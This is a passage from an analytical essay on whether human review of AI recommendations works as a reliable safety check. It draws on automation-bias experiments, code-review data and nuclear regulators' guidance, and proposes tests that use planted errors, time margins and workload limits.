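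Almost anyone could therefore have spotted the advisers' errors. Error rates also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.39, which is large for a rate that averages 0.35 and must lie between 0 and 1. Some participants must have followed the wrong advice most of the time and others hardly at all, so the average detection rate of 65% may describe few of them.

In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though the researchers had made it up. The suggestions were always right for the first 10 mammograms, so that the radiologists would learn to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. In one of two smaller comparisons, hospital residents read heart traces with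 a system that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate (Stein gives the figures). The other, in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, involves autism diagnosis.

| Task | Correct when the advice was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---:|---|
| Classifying cells, no warning about errors | 65% | 96% without advice |
| Classifying cells, with a warning | 68% | 96% without advice |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 19.8% | 79.7% with right advice |
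| Mammograms, moderately experienced readers | 24.8% | 81.3% with right advice |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 45.5% | 82.3% with right advice |
| Heart traces, hospital residents | 48% | 57% without advice |
| Autism diagnosis, clinicians | 40.0% | 62.5% with right advice |

Some comparisons in the last column use right advice as the baseline. The gap then exaggerates the harm if right advice raised accuracy above what the readers could manage alone. The cell and heart-trace experiments avoid this problem. Accuracy fell by about 30 points in one and 9 in the other, which shows how much the effect depends on the task.

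The mammogram result is still alarming, since even very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the cases in which the advice was wrong. But the advice was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Such frequent errors gave readers more chances to become suspicious, so rarer errors might be harder to catch.

People can follow advice they do not fully trust. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a small study, mostly of nurses, in which participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for counting what they approve. The same paper cites an opposite result from 2025, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and followed it more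 when it was right.

The dermatologists were specialists doing a familiar kind of task, which may explain the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. In all four, experts worked on tasks that matched their jobs. In the other nine, many participants were paid online workers who had good reason to work quickly and no stake in what they were judging, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the few studies that found it among experts doing realistic work.

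### Whether more time would help

The evidence is mixed on whether people accept wrong advice mainly because they are rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reviews earlier experiments on time pressure and concludes that its effect may depend on the task or context. If rushing is the main cause, a generous time margin should solve much of the problem.

An experiment in software review gives a reason to doubt that time alone is enough for people to catch errors. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs containing 48 planted faults in total. The developers worked alone on some programs and started from a review written by GPT-4 on others. They spent more than 50 hours on 72 reviews, an average of over 40 minutes each, and GPT-4's review did not save them time.

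Developers who started from a machine's review mostly looked at the lines it pointed to, while those working alone looked in more varied places. Those given the machine's review kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had listed and found more minor faults than they did alone, but no more serious ones. The experiment mainly tested omission, because the machine's list could leave out a planted fault. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current tools would probably list more of the faults. But when the researchers simulated a perfect tool, whose review listed every planted fault, developers still took as long as they did by hand and still concentrated on the listed places. Even ample time does little good if the reviewer spends it all confirming what the machine found.

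Whether people correct a mistake also depends on how much work it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A reviewer who can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a page to reject it has a reason to approve it, whatever the time limit.

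Nuclear safety reviews can last months, so Stein expects different problems from those in a cockpit. Reviewers may get used to a reliable tool over the years, lose the skill of doing the analysis by hand, or assume that somebody else has checked the output. He presents these as plausible risks because too few regulators use AI this way for anyone to have measured them.

### What improves detection, and by how much

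Warnings are easy to give but seem weak. In the cell experiment, telling participants that the AI could make mistakes lowered their error rate on images with wrong advice only from 35% to 32%. The warning made a larger difference in the second phase, when the error rate was 24% without it and 15% with it. People who had never received advice got 6% wrong.

Explanations have also helped less than hoped. Stein summarises a large study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases. A systematically biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model explained its output, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

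In an earlier Halden experiment, operators had displays showing what the plant's automation was doing and why. Bye reports that the operators trusted the automation more and worked with it better, but became worse at detecting disturbances. An explanation helps a reviewer only if it contains something the reviewer can check; otherwise it may just make the advice more persuasive.

Having people decide before they see the advice looks more promising. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared how accurately people read X-rays before and after AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students, much less than the gaps in the mammogram study. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar order to compare the US Military Academy with the general public. It found that people abandoned their own identification for a wrong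 one from the machine at rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

Researchers often use this order to isolate the harm. For example, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) counts a case as automation bias only if the person's first answer was right, the AI was wrong, and the person then changed to a wrong answer. According to Stein, clinicians make such changes at a rate of 6% to 11% in controlled studies.

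Rates like these can look better than they are because they are taken over all answers, including those where the advice was right. If the advice is wrong in 30% of cases and 8% of all answers change from right to wrong, people give up a correct answer in more than a quarter of the cases where the advice is wrong. None of these studies randomly assigned people to decide before or after seeing the advice, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from deciding first. Deciding first also means doing the whole job by hand, which removes much of the reason for using a machine.

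Independent information should help people catch errors, as a second pressure gauge does, but there is little direct evidence on how much. Halden researchers found that shift technical advisers, who are supposed to give the crew an independent view, tended to become ordinary members of the team and take on tasks from the supervisor. Bye reports that an adviser had a better overview when watching the crew on video from another room. Adding people does not necessarily add independence. In an experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but merely having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect.

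Another approach is to plant errors during training or ordinary work. Stein reports that deliberate failures in aviation training reduce automation bias more than warnings alone, but do not eliminate it. A short course is unlikely to be enough. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes research concluding that good AI performance and brief training do not guarantee safe results, and that organisations should test people and algorithms together, including when the algorithm performs badly.

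Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, suggests randomly mixing bad advice with good to keep operators alert. He says this may be "a too wild idea", and nobody appears to have tested it in a control room. Any such scheme would have to guarantee that no planted error reached the plant.

One clear advantage of planted errors is that they produce a detection rate. If a reviewer finds 45 out of 50, the estimated rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. That is imprecise but much better than a guess. But the estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if reviewers check more carefully because they know tests are coming.

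### Whether the pair does better than either alone

Advice can still be useful when people miss many of its errors. Stein cites a randomised trial in which help from GPT-4 raised the accuracy of decisions about patients with chest pain from 47% to 65% in one group of patients and from 63% to 80% in another. In the X-ray study, right feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points, nearly three times as much as wrong feedback lowered it. At those rates, the AI would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time. For the clinicians in 13 states, accurate advice added only 2.9 to 4.4 points and biased advice took away 11.3, so by a similar calculation the advice would have to be accurate more than 72% to 80% of the time.

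But these results compare people who have advice with people who don't. Justifying the human check also requires knowing how accurate the machine would be without it. The mammogram study allows a rough comparison. Its simulated system was right in 28 of the last 40 cases, or 70%. If the accuracy figures in the table apply to those cases, very experienced readers using the suggestions would be right about 71% of the time and inexperienced readers about 62%.

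The most experienced readers therefore added almost nothing to the machine's accuracy, and the inexperienced ones reduced it. They accepted most of its errors and also overruled some of its correct suggestions. This is one artificial task, and the experts might have done better with a less persuasive introduction to the product. A check can still be worthwhile if people catch the most harmful errors, and an average does not show whether they do. None of these experiments demonstrates that a person and a machine together do better than either alone.

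### Review when machines write most of the code

Experiments usually give reviewers a fixed number of cases, but at work people have more to check when a machine produces more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the product.

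By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a change had also risen, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
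|---|---:|---:|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If the 89% is a fair baseline for early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because both their share and the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comments. The record doesn't show whether those approvals followed a careful reading or a glance.

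He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and code authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Automated review may also have caught some of the problems that people no longer looked for.

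The study does not show that the reviewers were still finding errors. Nobody planted errors to test them, so the number they missed is unknown. Lenient reviewers would also produce a high merge rate, because they approve good and bad changes alike. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and a hidden security flaw could go unnoticed for longer than the study lasted. The researchers say that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain, and that the company's label for AI-written changes may favour safer ones.

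Among changes by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. After the company set its goal, the AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The decline in human review therefore seems to come more from the volume of work and the company's decision to automate reviews than from reviewers trusting AI-written code.

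Studies of public code found similar results, though they differ on the size of the effect. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without traceable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to how reviewers treat its work.

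The workload explanation fits the heaviest users of AI better. In early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators" already received less review than others, with a review rate of about 50%. That rate later fell below 30%.

### Drivers who get an alarm

Studies of drivers taking over from an automated car measure something much closer to a nuclear operator's response time. In a typical simulator experiment, the car drives itself until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then sounds an alarm. Researchers record how long the driver takes to steer or brake. The alarm gives every driver a starting time, and after enough runs the researchers can see how slow the slowest drivers are.

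Suppose an alarm sounds 10 seconds before a lane ends and a driver needs 4 seconds to take over. These numbers are invented, but the 6-second margin means the same as it would for an operator turning a valve. By contrast, the time someone spends reviewing a machine's recommendation doesn't show whether they caught an error. The review starts when the recommendation arrives, whether it is right or wrong, and a reviewer who takes 4 minutes to approve a dangerous mistake has the same recorded time as one who takes 4 minutes to approve a correct answer.

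Taking over promptly does not guarantee the right action. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged after ice affected the airspeed sensors, and Stein notes that the crew's decisions did not fit the manual recovery the situation required. If a car fails to detect an obstacle, the driver has to notice it without an alarm. No response time can be recorded for a driver who never notices it.

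## Applying the nuclear criteria to a human check on machine advice

Suppose a nuclear plant uses AI software to analyse sensor data and recommend which maintenance jobs to postpone. An engineer reviews each recommendation before it takes effect. If the plant's safety analysis relies on the engineer to stop wrong recommendations, this human check is a credited action, like opening a valve after a fire.

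In this invented example, the engineer has 60 minutes to reject a recommendation. After that, the plant sends the workers and spare parts elsewhere and can't do the job until its next shutdown. A careful review takes 30 minutes.

### Translating the criteria

The table applies the criteria in NUREG-1852 to the engineer's review.

| Criterion | Reopening a valve after a fire | Reviewing a recommendation |
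|---|---|---|
| Harm | The reactor loses cooling | A pump fails because the plant skipped maintenance it needed |
| Cue | A low flow reading | A sign that the recommendation is wrong, such as rising vibration in the pump |
| Time available | From the cue until harm follows | 60 minutes, from the recommendation's arrival until the plant can no longer reverse it |
| Time required | Diagnose, travel, act and confirm the result | 30 minutes to notice a problem, verify it, decide and override the software |
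| Time margin | Covers locked doors, slow crews and mistakes | Covers missing records, slow reviewers and interruptions |
| Independent information | Readings that one damaged cable cannot falsify together | Readings and records that reach the engineer without passing through the software |
| Staffing | An operator with no firefighting or control room duties | A reviewer with no competing work, and enough reviewers for the busiest hour |
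| Procedure | Which valve to open, and which readings call for it | What to compare, when to reject, and who decides in doubtful cases |
| Training | The route, tools and breathing apparatus | The software's known faults, with practice in finding them |
| Demonstration | A timed performance by an established crew | Ordinary reviews with planted errors, recording which ones the reviewer catches and how quickly |

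Timing and staffing are the easiest criteria to apply. The review takes 30 of the 60 minutes available, which leaves a time margin of 100% and would meet a factor of 2. But if three recommendations arrive together, a single engineer will finish them after 30, 60 and 90 minutes, so the third review will be 30 minutes late. A plant would have the same problem if one operator had to work three valves in the same period.

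The time available depends on when the decision becomes irreversible. If the plant could put the job back on the schedule any time before the pump wore out, the engineer might have months instead of an hour, but the extra time would help only if somebody looked at the decision again.

Of the nuclear criteria, the demonstration has to change the most. Timing an operator who already knows which valve to open is informative because the operator still has to get there and turn the handwheel. But the hardest part of checking machine advice is recognizing that a recommendation is wrong, so the plant has to hide the errors among ordinary recommendations when it tests an engineer.

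### A cue to review, but not to reject

A fire usually sets off a detector, but a wrong recommendation may look exactly like a right one. The engineer starts a review when a recommendation arrives, much as operators start a preventive action when a fire is confirmed. Rejecting a wrong one is more like a reactive action, because the engineer first has to notice that something is wrong.

A fire can also close a valve without setting off an alarm, but anyone who looks at the valve can see whether it is open. Checking a machine's recommendation to postpone maintenance on a pump is harder, because the engineer has to judge whether the pump will last.

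Three things can happen to a wrong recommendation. The engineer may not notice the error, may notice it but reject the recommendation too late, or may stop it in time. The check fails in the first two cases, so:

P(check fails) = P(error not noticed) + P(noticed) × P(too late)

P(too late) is the probability that an engineer who has noticed the error misses the deadline. Suppose the engineer notices 70% of errors and is late with 1% of those. The lognormal model gives this 1% for a factor of 2 when σ is 0.3. The probability of failure is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.307, compared with 0.30 if time were unlimited.

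The table compares this case with two others. All the probabilities are invented.

| Situation | Noticed | Too late, if noticed | Check fails | Check fails with unlimited time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong advice without a cue | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.300 |
| Wrong advice, with better detection | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 0.200 |
| A fault with a clear alarm | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.010 |

Raising detection from 70% to 80% reduces the probability of failure about 14 times as much as eliminating lateness would. But if an alarm makes almost everyone notice the fault, lateness causes most of the failures, and extra time is a good remedy.

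The best objection to this calculation is that an engineer with more time might notice more errors. If another half hour raised detection from 70% to 75%, the probability of failure would fall to about 0.26. The plant would have to measure this benefit, because the experiments on time pressure have had mixed results.

### What nuclear regulators say about human review

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC published shared principles for AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. It is not a requirement or formal guidance.

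Where a failure could seriously affect safety, the regulators ask whether people can verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it. They think this is possible for software that helps design or maintain safety systems, and call for a robust verification process because a hidden error could do serious harm. For software that helps control or protect the reactor, people may not be able to verify the output within a reasonable time. In that case, either the AI must work properly or a more dependable system must limit the damage.

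This distinction resembles the NRC's test of whether a manual action is feasible. But CNSC, ONR and NRC also recognise that having time to check is not enough, because a complacent reviewer is no longer an effective backup. They suggest conventional software safeguards, better training, and alarms for when the AI's performance is questionable.

They also describe a case like the invented one above, in which an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which cause more reactor shutdowns and put extra demand on the safety systems. An error in advice about ordinary equipment can therefore affect safety indirectly, long after somebody has approved the advice.

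In September 2024, the NRC held a public workshop on how its existing regulations apply to AI. According to the NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, workshops in this series help the agency prepare for safety reviews of future AI applications.

ONR has since commissioned a study from the safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to the risk an AI failure would pose. If a system acts largely on its own, people may be able to do little more than examine its logs and look for trends afterwards. Adelard thinks AI will probably not be an option for some highly critical functions.

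ONR also worked with other regulators and nuclear companies on a seven-month "sandbox", a structured setting for exploring how to assure new technology (ONR, 2026). They examined two proposed uses of AI that classifies images, such as X-rays of manufactured parts. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with UK regulation, but it is not a formal regulatory position.

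ONR warns that people who review AI output can make errors by trusting it too much, and that they may get tired, lose attention or struggle to take over in an urgent situation. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, also has to consider whether staff will lose skills by relying on AI. ONR considers this particularly important when a person makes the final decision. An engineer who always uses software to assess pumps may eventually be unable to tell when the software's advice is wrong.

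A related international project looked at AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time, which could leave reviewers much less time. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants developed a mock safety case. The exercise let regulators and industry discuss a realistic system without approving one.

Neither the 2024 joint paper nor ONR's sandbox findings on human oversight give numerical credit to a human check. It is unclear whether any regulator has accepted a number for a particular system. Regulators already use failure probabilities for other operator actions, so they might not object in principle to one for a human check. But CNSC, ONR and NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

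To calculate the risk, a plant would need to know the probability that the software is wrong as well as the reviewers' detection rate. If the reviewing engineer stops about 70% of wrong recommendations and the software is wrong 1% of the time, then out of every 1,000 recommendations, about 3 wrong ones get through. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, about 30 get through.

### Information that does not come from the machine

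The nuclear criteria rest on the assumption that operators can compare a suspicious reading with an independent one. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that reactor operators can learn a conventional control circuit's logic well enough to tell when the circuit is not working as expected, and can check a reading against other instruments. Operators have much less information for checking an AI system that doesn't show how it reached its output.

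The engineer should not treat a "confidence" score displayed by the software, such as 98%, as a second opinion. Adelard explains that these scores almost always come from the AI component or depend on its outputs. They are approximations at best, and a plant should not interpret them as probabilities or use them to calculate reliability.

The plant can choose what the engineer sees when checking the machine's advice. It can provide the original vibration readings, the last inspection report and the manufacturer's limits, or send someone to look at the pump. Conventional software can also reject impossible outputs, such as a recommendation to skip maintenance on a pump that the plant has already removed.

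Independent evidence sometimes makes checking much easier than producing an answer. Adelard gives the example of AI that searches for a better design, which engineers then test with conventional models. The AI can fail most of the time and still be useful, but only if the tests reliably identify a good design. Adelard notes that if a conventional system could always work out the right answer, the plant would probably use it instead of AI.

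A prediction of how long a pump will last is harder to verify. The engineer may find an obvious contradiction in the records, but finding none doesn't show that the prediction is right.

### Updates that change the errors

A handwheel usually turns the same way from year to year, but an AI model may make different mistakes after an update or a change in its input data. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that evidence of past performance can quickly become obsolete if a system adapts during use. In its analysis, Adelard mostly assumes that a model stops learning before deployment, because it considers it infeasible in most cases to show that a continuously learning system is safe.

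A plant can keep the software version fixed and test the check again after each significant change. ONR suggests a way of judging whether a change affects the inputs, the model's behaviour or later safety functions, and does not think every change needs a complete new assessment. A new font on the screen might need only a brief trial, but a newly trained model could require a test with a full set of planted errors.

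The plant should test the engineer and the software together, because an update that improves the software can make the human check worse. As an invented example, suppose that 100 in 10,000 recommendations are wrong and the engineer misses 30 of them. An update reduces the errors to 40, but the engineer becomes more trusting and catches a smaller share of them. If the engineer catches 40%, 24 errors get through and the plant is still safer than before. If the engineer catches only 20%, 32 get through and the plant is less safe than before.

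### Errors too rare to keep people alert

When a system is rarely wrong, its reviewers get little practice at catching errors. An engineer who spends six hours a day on 30-minute reviews can complete 60 in a five-day week. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, the engineer will see a real error about once every four months.

Serious plant fires are also rare, and operators stay prepared through drills. The plant could similarly insert one test error a week into the machine's advice. The engineer would then see about 17 test errors for every real one, and would have a reason to keep looking.

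This seems the most promising reply, although the engineer has to spend time on false cases. Planted errors also change the work being measured. If they keep the engineer alert, the plant can claim the measured detection rate only while it continues to use them.

### Planted errors that differ from real ones

When a plant inserts deliberate errors to test the human check, it can use only errors that somebody has thought of. Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could identify every possible wrong output from a complex AI component. The plant may also have few real examples to draw on. ONR describes a similar problem in training AI to inspect parts, where high manufacturing standards leave few defects to learn from and developers may need artificial ones.

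Suppose 80% of the planted errors are obvious and the engineer catches 95% of those, while the other 20% are subtle and the engineer catches 40%. The overall detection rate is 84%. If the real errors are 20% obvious and 80% subtle, the same engineer will catch only 51% of them. The test's overall rate would then be misleading, even though its rate for each kind of error is accurate.

The plant can reduce this problem by reporting a separate rate for each kind of error and by using mistakes the software has actually made. ONR suggests using trials and early operation, with strict controls, to learn how often an AI system makes false detections and misses real problems. Those records would be a better source of planted errors than the test designers' imagination, but they would not include new kinds of error that appear after an update.

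### Where the method fits

The nuclear method fits best when the machine's fault triggers an independent alarm. If conventional software detects that an AI system has stopped working or produced an impossible value, the person has a clear cue, and the main question is whether they can take over in time. A time margin is then about as useful as it is for an operator reopening a valve.

It also fits when people can reverse the action and will have another chance to notice the error. If an initial review misses 30% of errors and an inspection a month later misses half of those, 15% remain. The inspection's miss rate has to come from errors that the first review missed, because those are probably harder to find than average.

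The third good case is when the kinds of error are known, because the plant can then insert realistic examples into tests. ONR considers it easier for a person to validate AI that looks for a defect in an X-ray than generative AI with many purposes. The reviewer has the X-ray and a definite question to answer. A system that writes open-ended advice about any part of the plant could be wrong in far more ways, so a good result in one test would be weak evidence of performance on the next task.

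### What a credible claim would need

To claim that the check is reliable, the plant needs a detection rate with its uncertainty. If reviewers miss 5% of errors, the chance that they catch all n independent planted errors is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 errors and 4.8% for 59. Catching all 59 would therefore support a claim, with 95% confidence, that reviewers miss at most 5% of errors like those in the test.

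The table shows how many planted errors the plant would need for other claims at the same confidence.

| Claimed maximum miss rate | Tests needed if reviewers miss none | Tests needed if reviewers miss one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 9 | 14 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The plant has to choose the number of tests and the number of misses it will allow before it starts. Otherwise it could keep adding tests until the result looked good enough. It also needs 59 different errors, because if ten engineers each catch the same six, the 60 successes are evidence about only six errors.

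A single engineer tested with one planted error a week would need more than a year to complete 59 tests, and the plant might update the software several times in that period. Five engineers could finish in about 12 weeks if the plant combined their results, but this would give an average for the group, and one careless engineer could still miss far more than 5% of the errors.

The second requirement is a time margin. The plant should time the reviews in which engineers catch planted errors. If it counts a test as a success only when the engineer rejects the recommendation within 60 minutes, then 59 successes limit the combined rate of errors missed or caught late to 5%. The margin would then have to cover conditions the test left out, such as a records system failure.

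The plant should also measure how often engineers reject correct advice, because an engineer who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate but make the software useless. ONR discusses a similar trade-off when AI looks for defects, since a missed defect is a safety risk and a false detection creates extra work. If 10 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an engineer who rejects 5% of the correct ones adds about 50 unnecessary maintenance jobs while stopping about 7 wrong recommendations.

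The claim also needs a workload limit. If the plant tests engineers at 12 reviews a day, the result doesn't apply at 24, when they have only 15 minutes for each. The limit has to cover peaks as well as the daily total, since three recommendations can arrive together on an otherwise quiet day. Once the plant reaches the limit, it has to add reviewers or hold recommendations back. It should not let them take effect just because nobody has had time to reject them.

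Finally, the plant needs to decide in advance what will trigger a new test. Triggers could include a real error that an engineer misses, or any change that could affect the result, such as a new model, different input data, a redesigned screen or a change of reviewers. The plant should also repeat the test at regular intervals in case people become less careful without any visible change.

The NRC recommends repeated demonstrations for complicated manual actions, including those that involve many readings or an ambiguous situation. Reviewing machine advice often involves both. If a later demonstration fails, the NRC expects the plant to correct the problem or find another way to protect the reactor. By the same standard, if engineers failed a new test with planted errors, the plant would have to stop relying on their review until it had fixed the problem, even if they finished every review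 on time.
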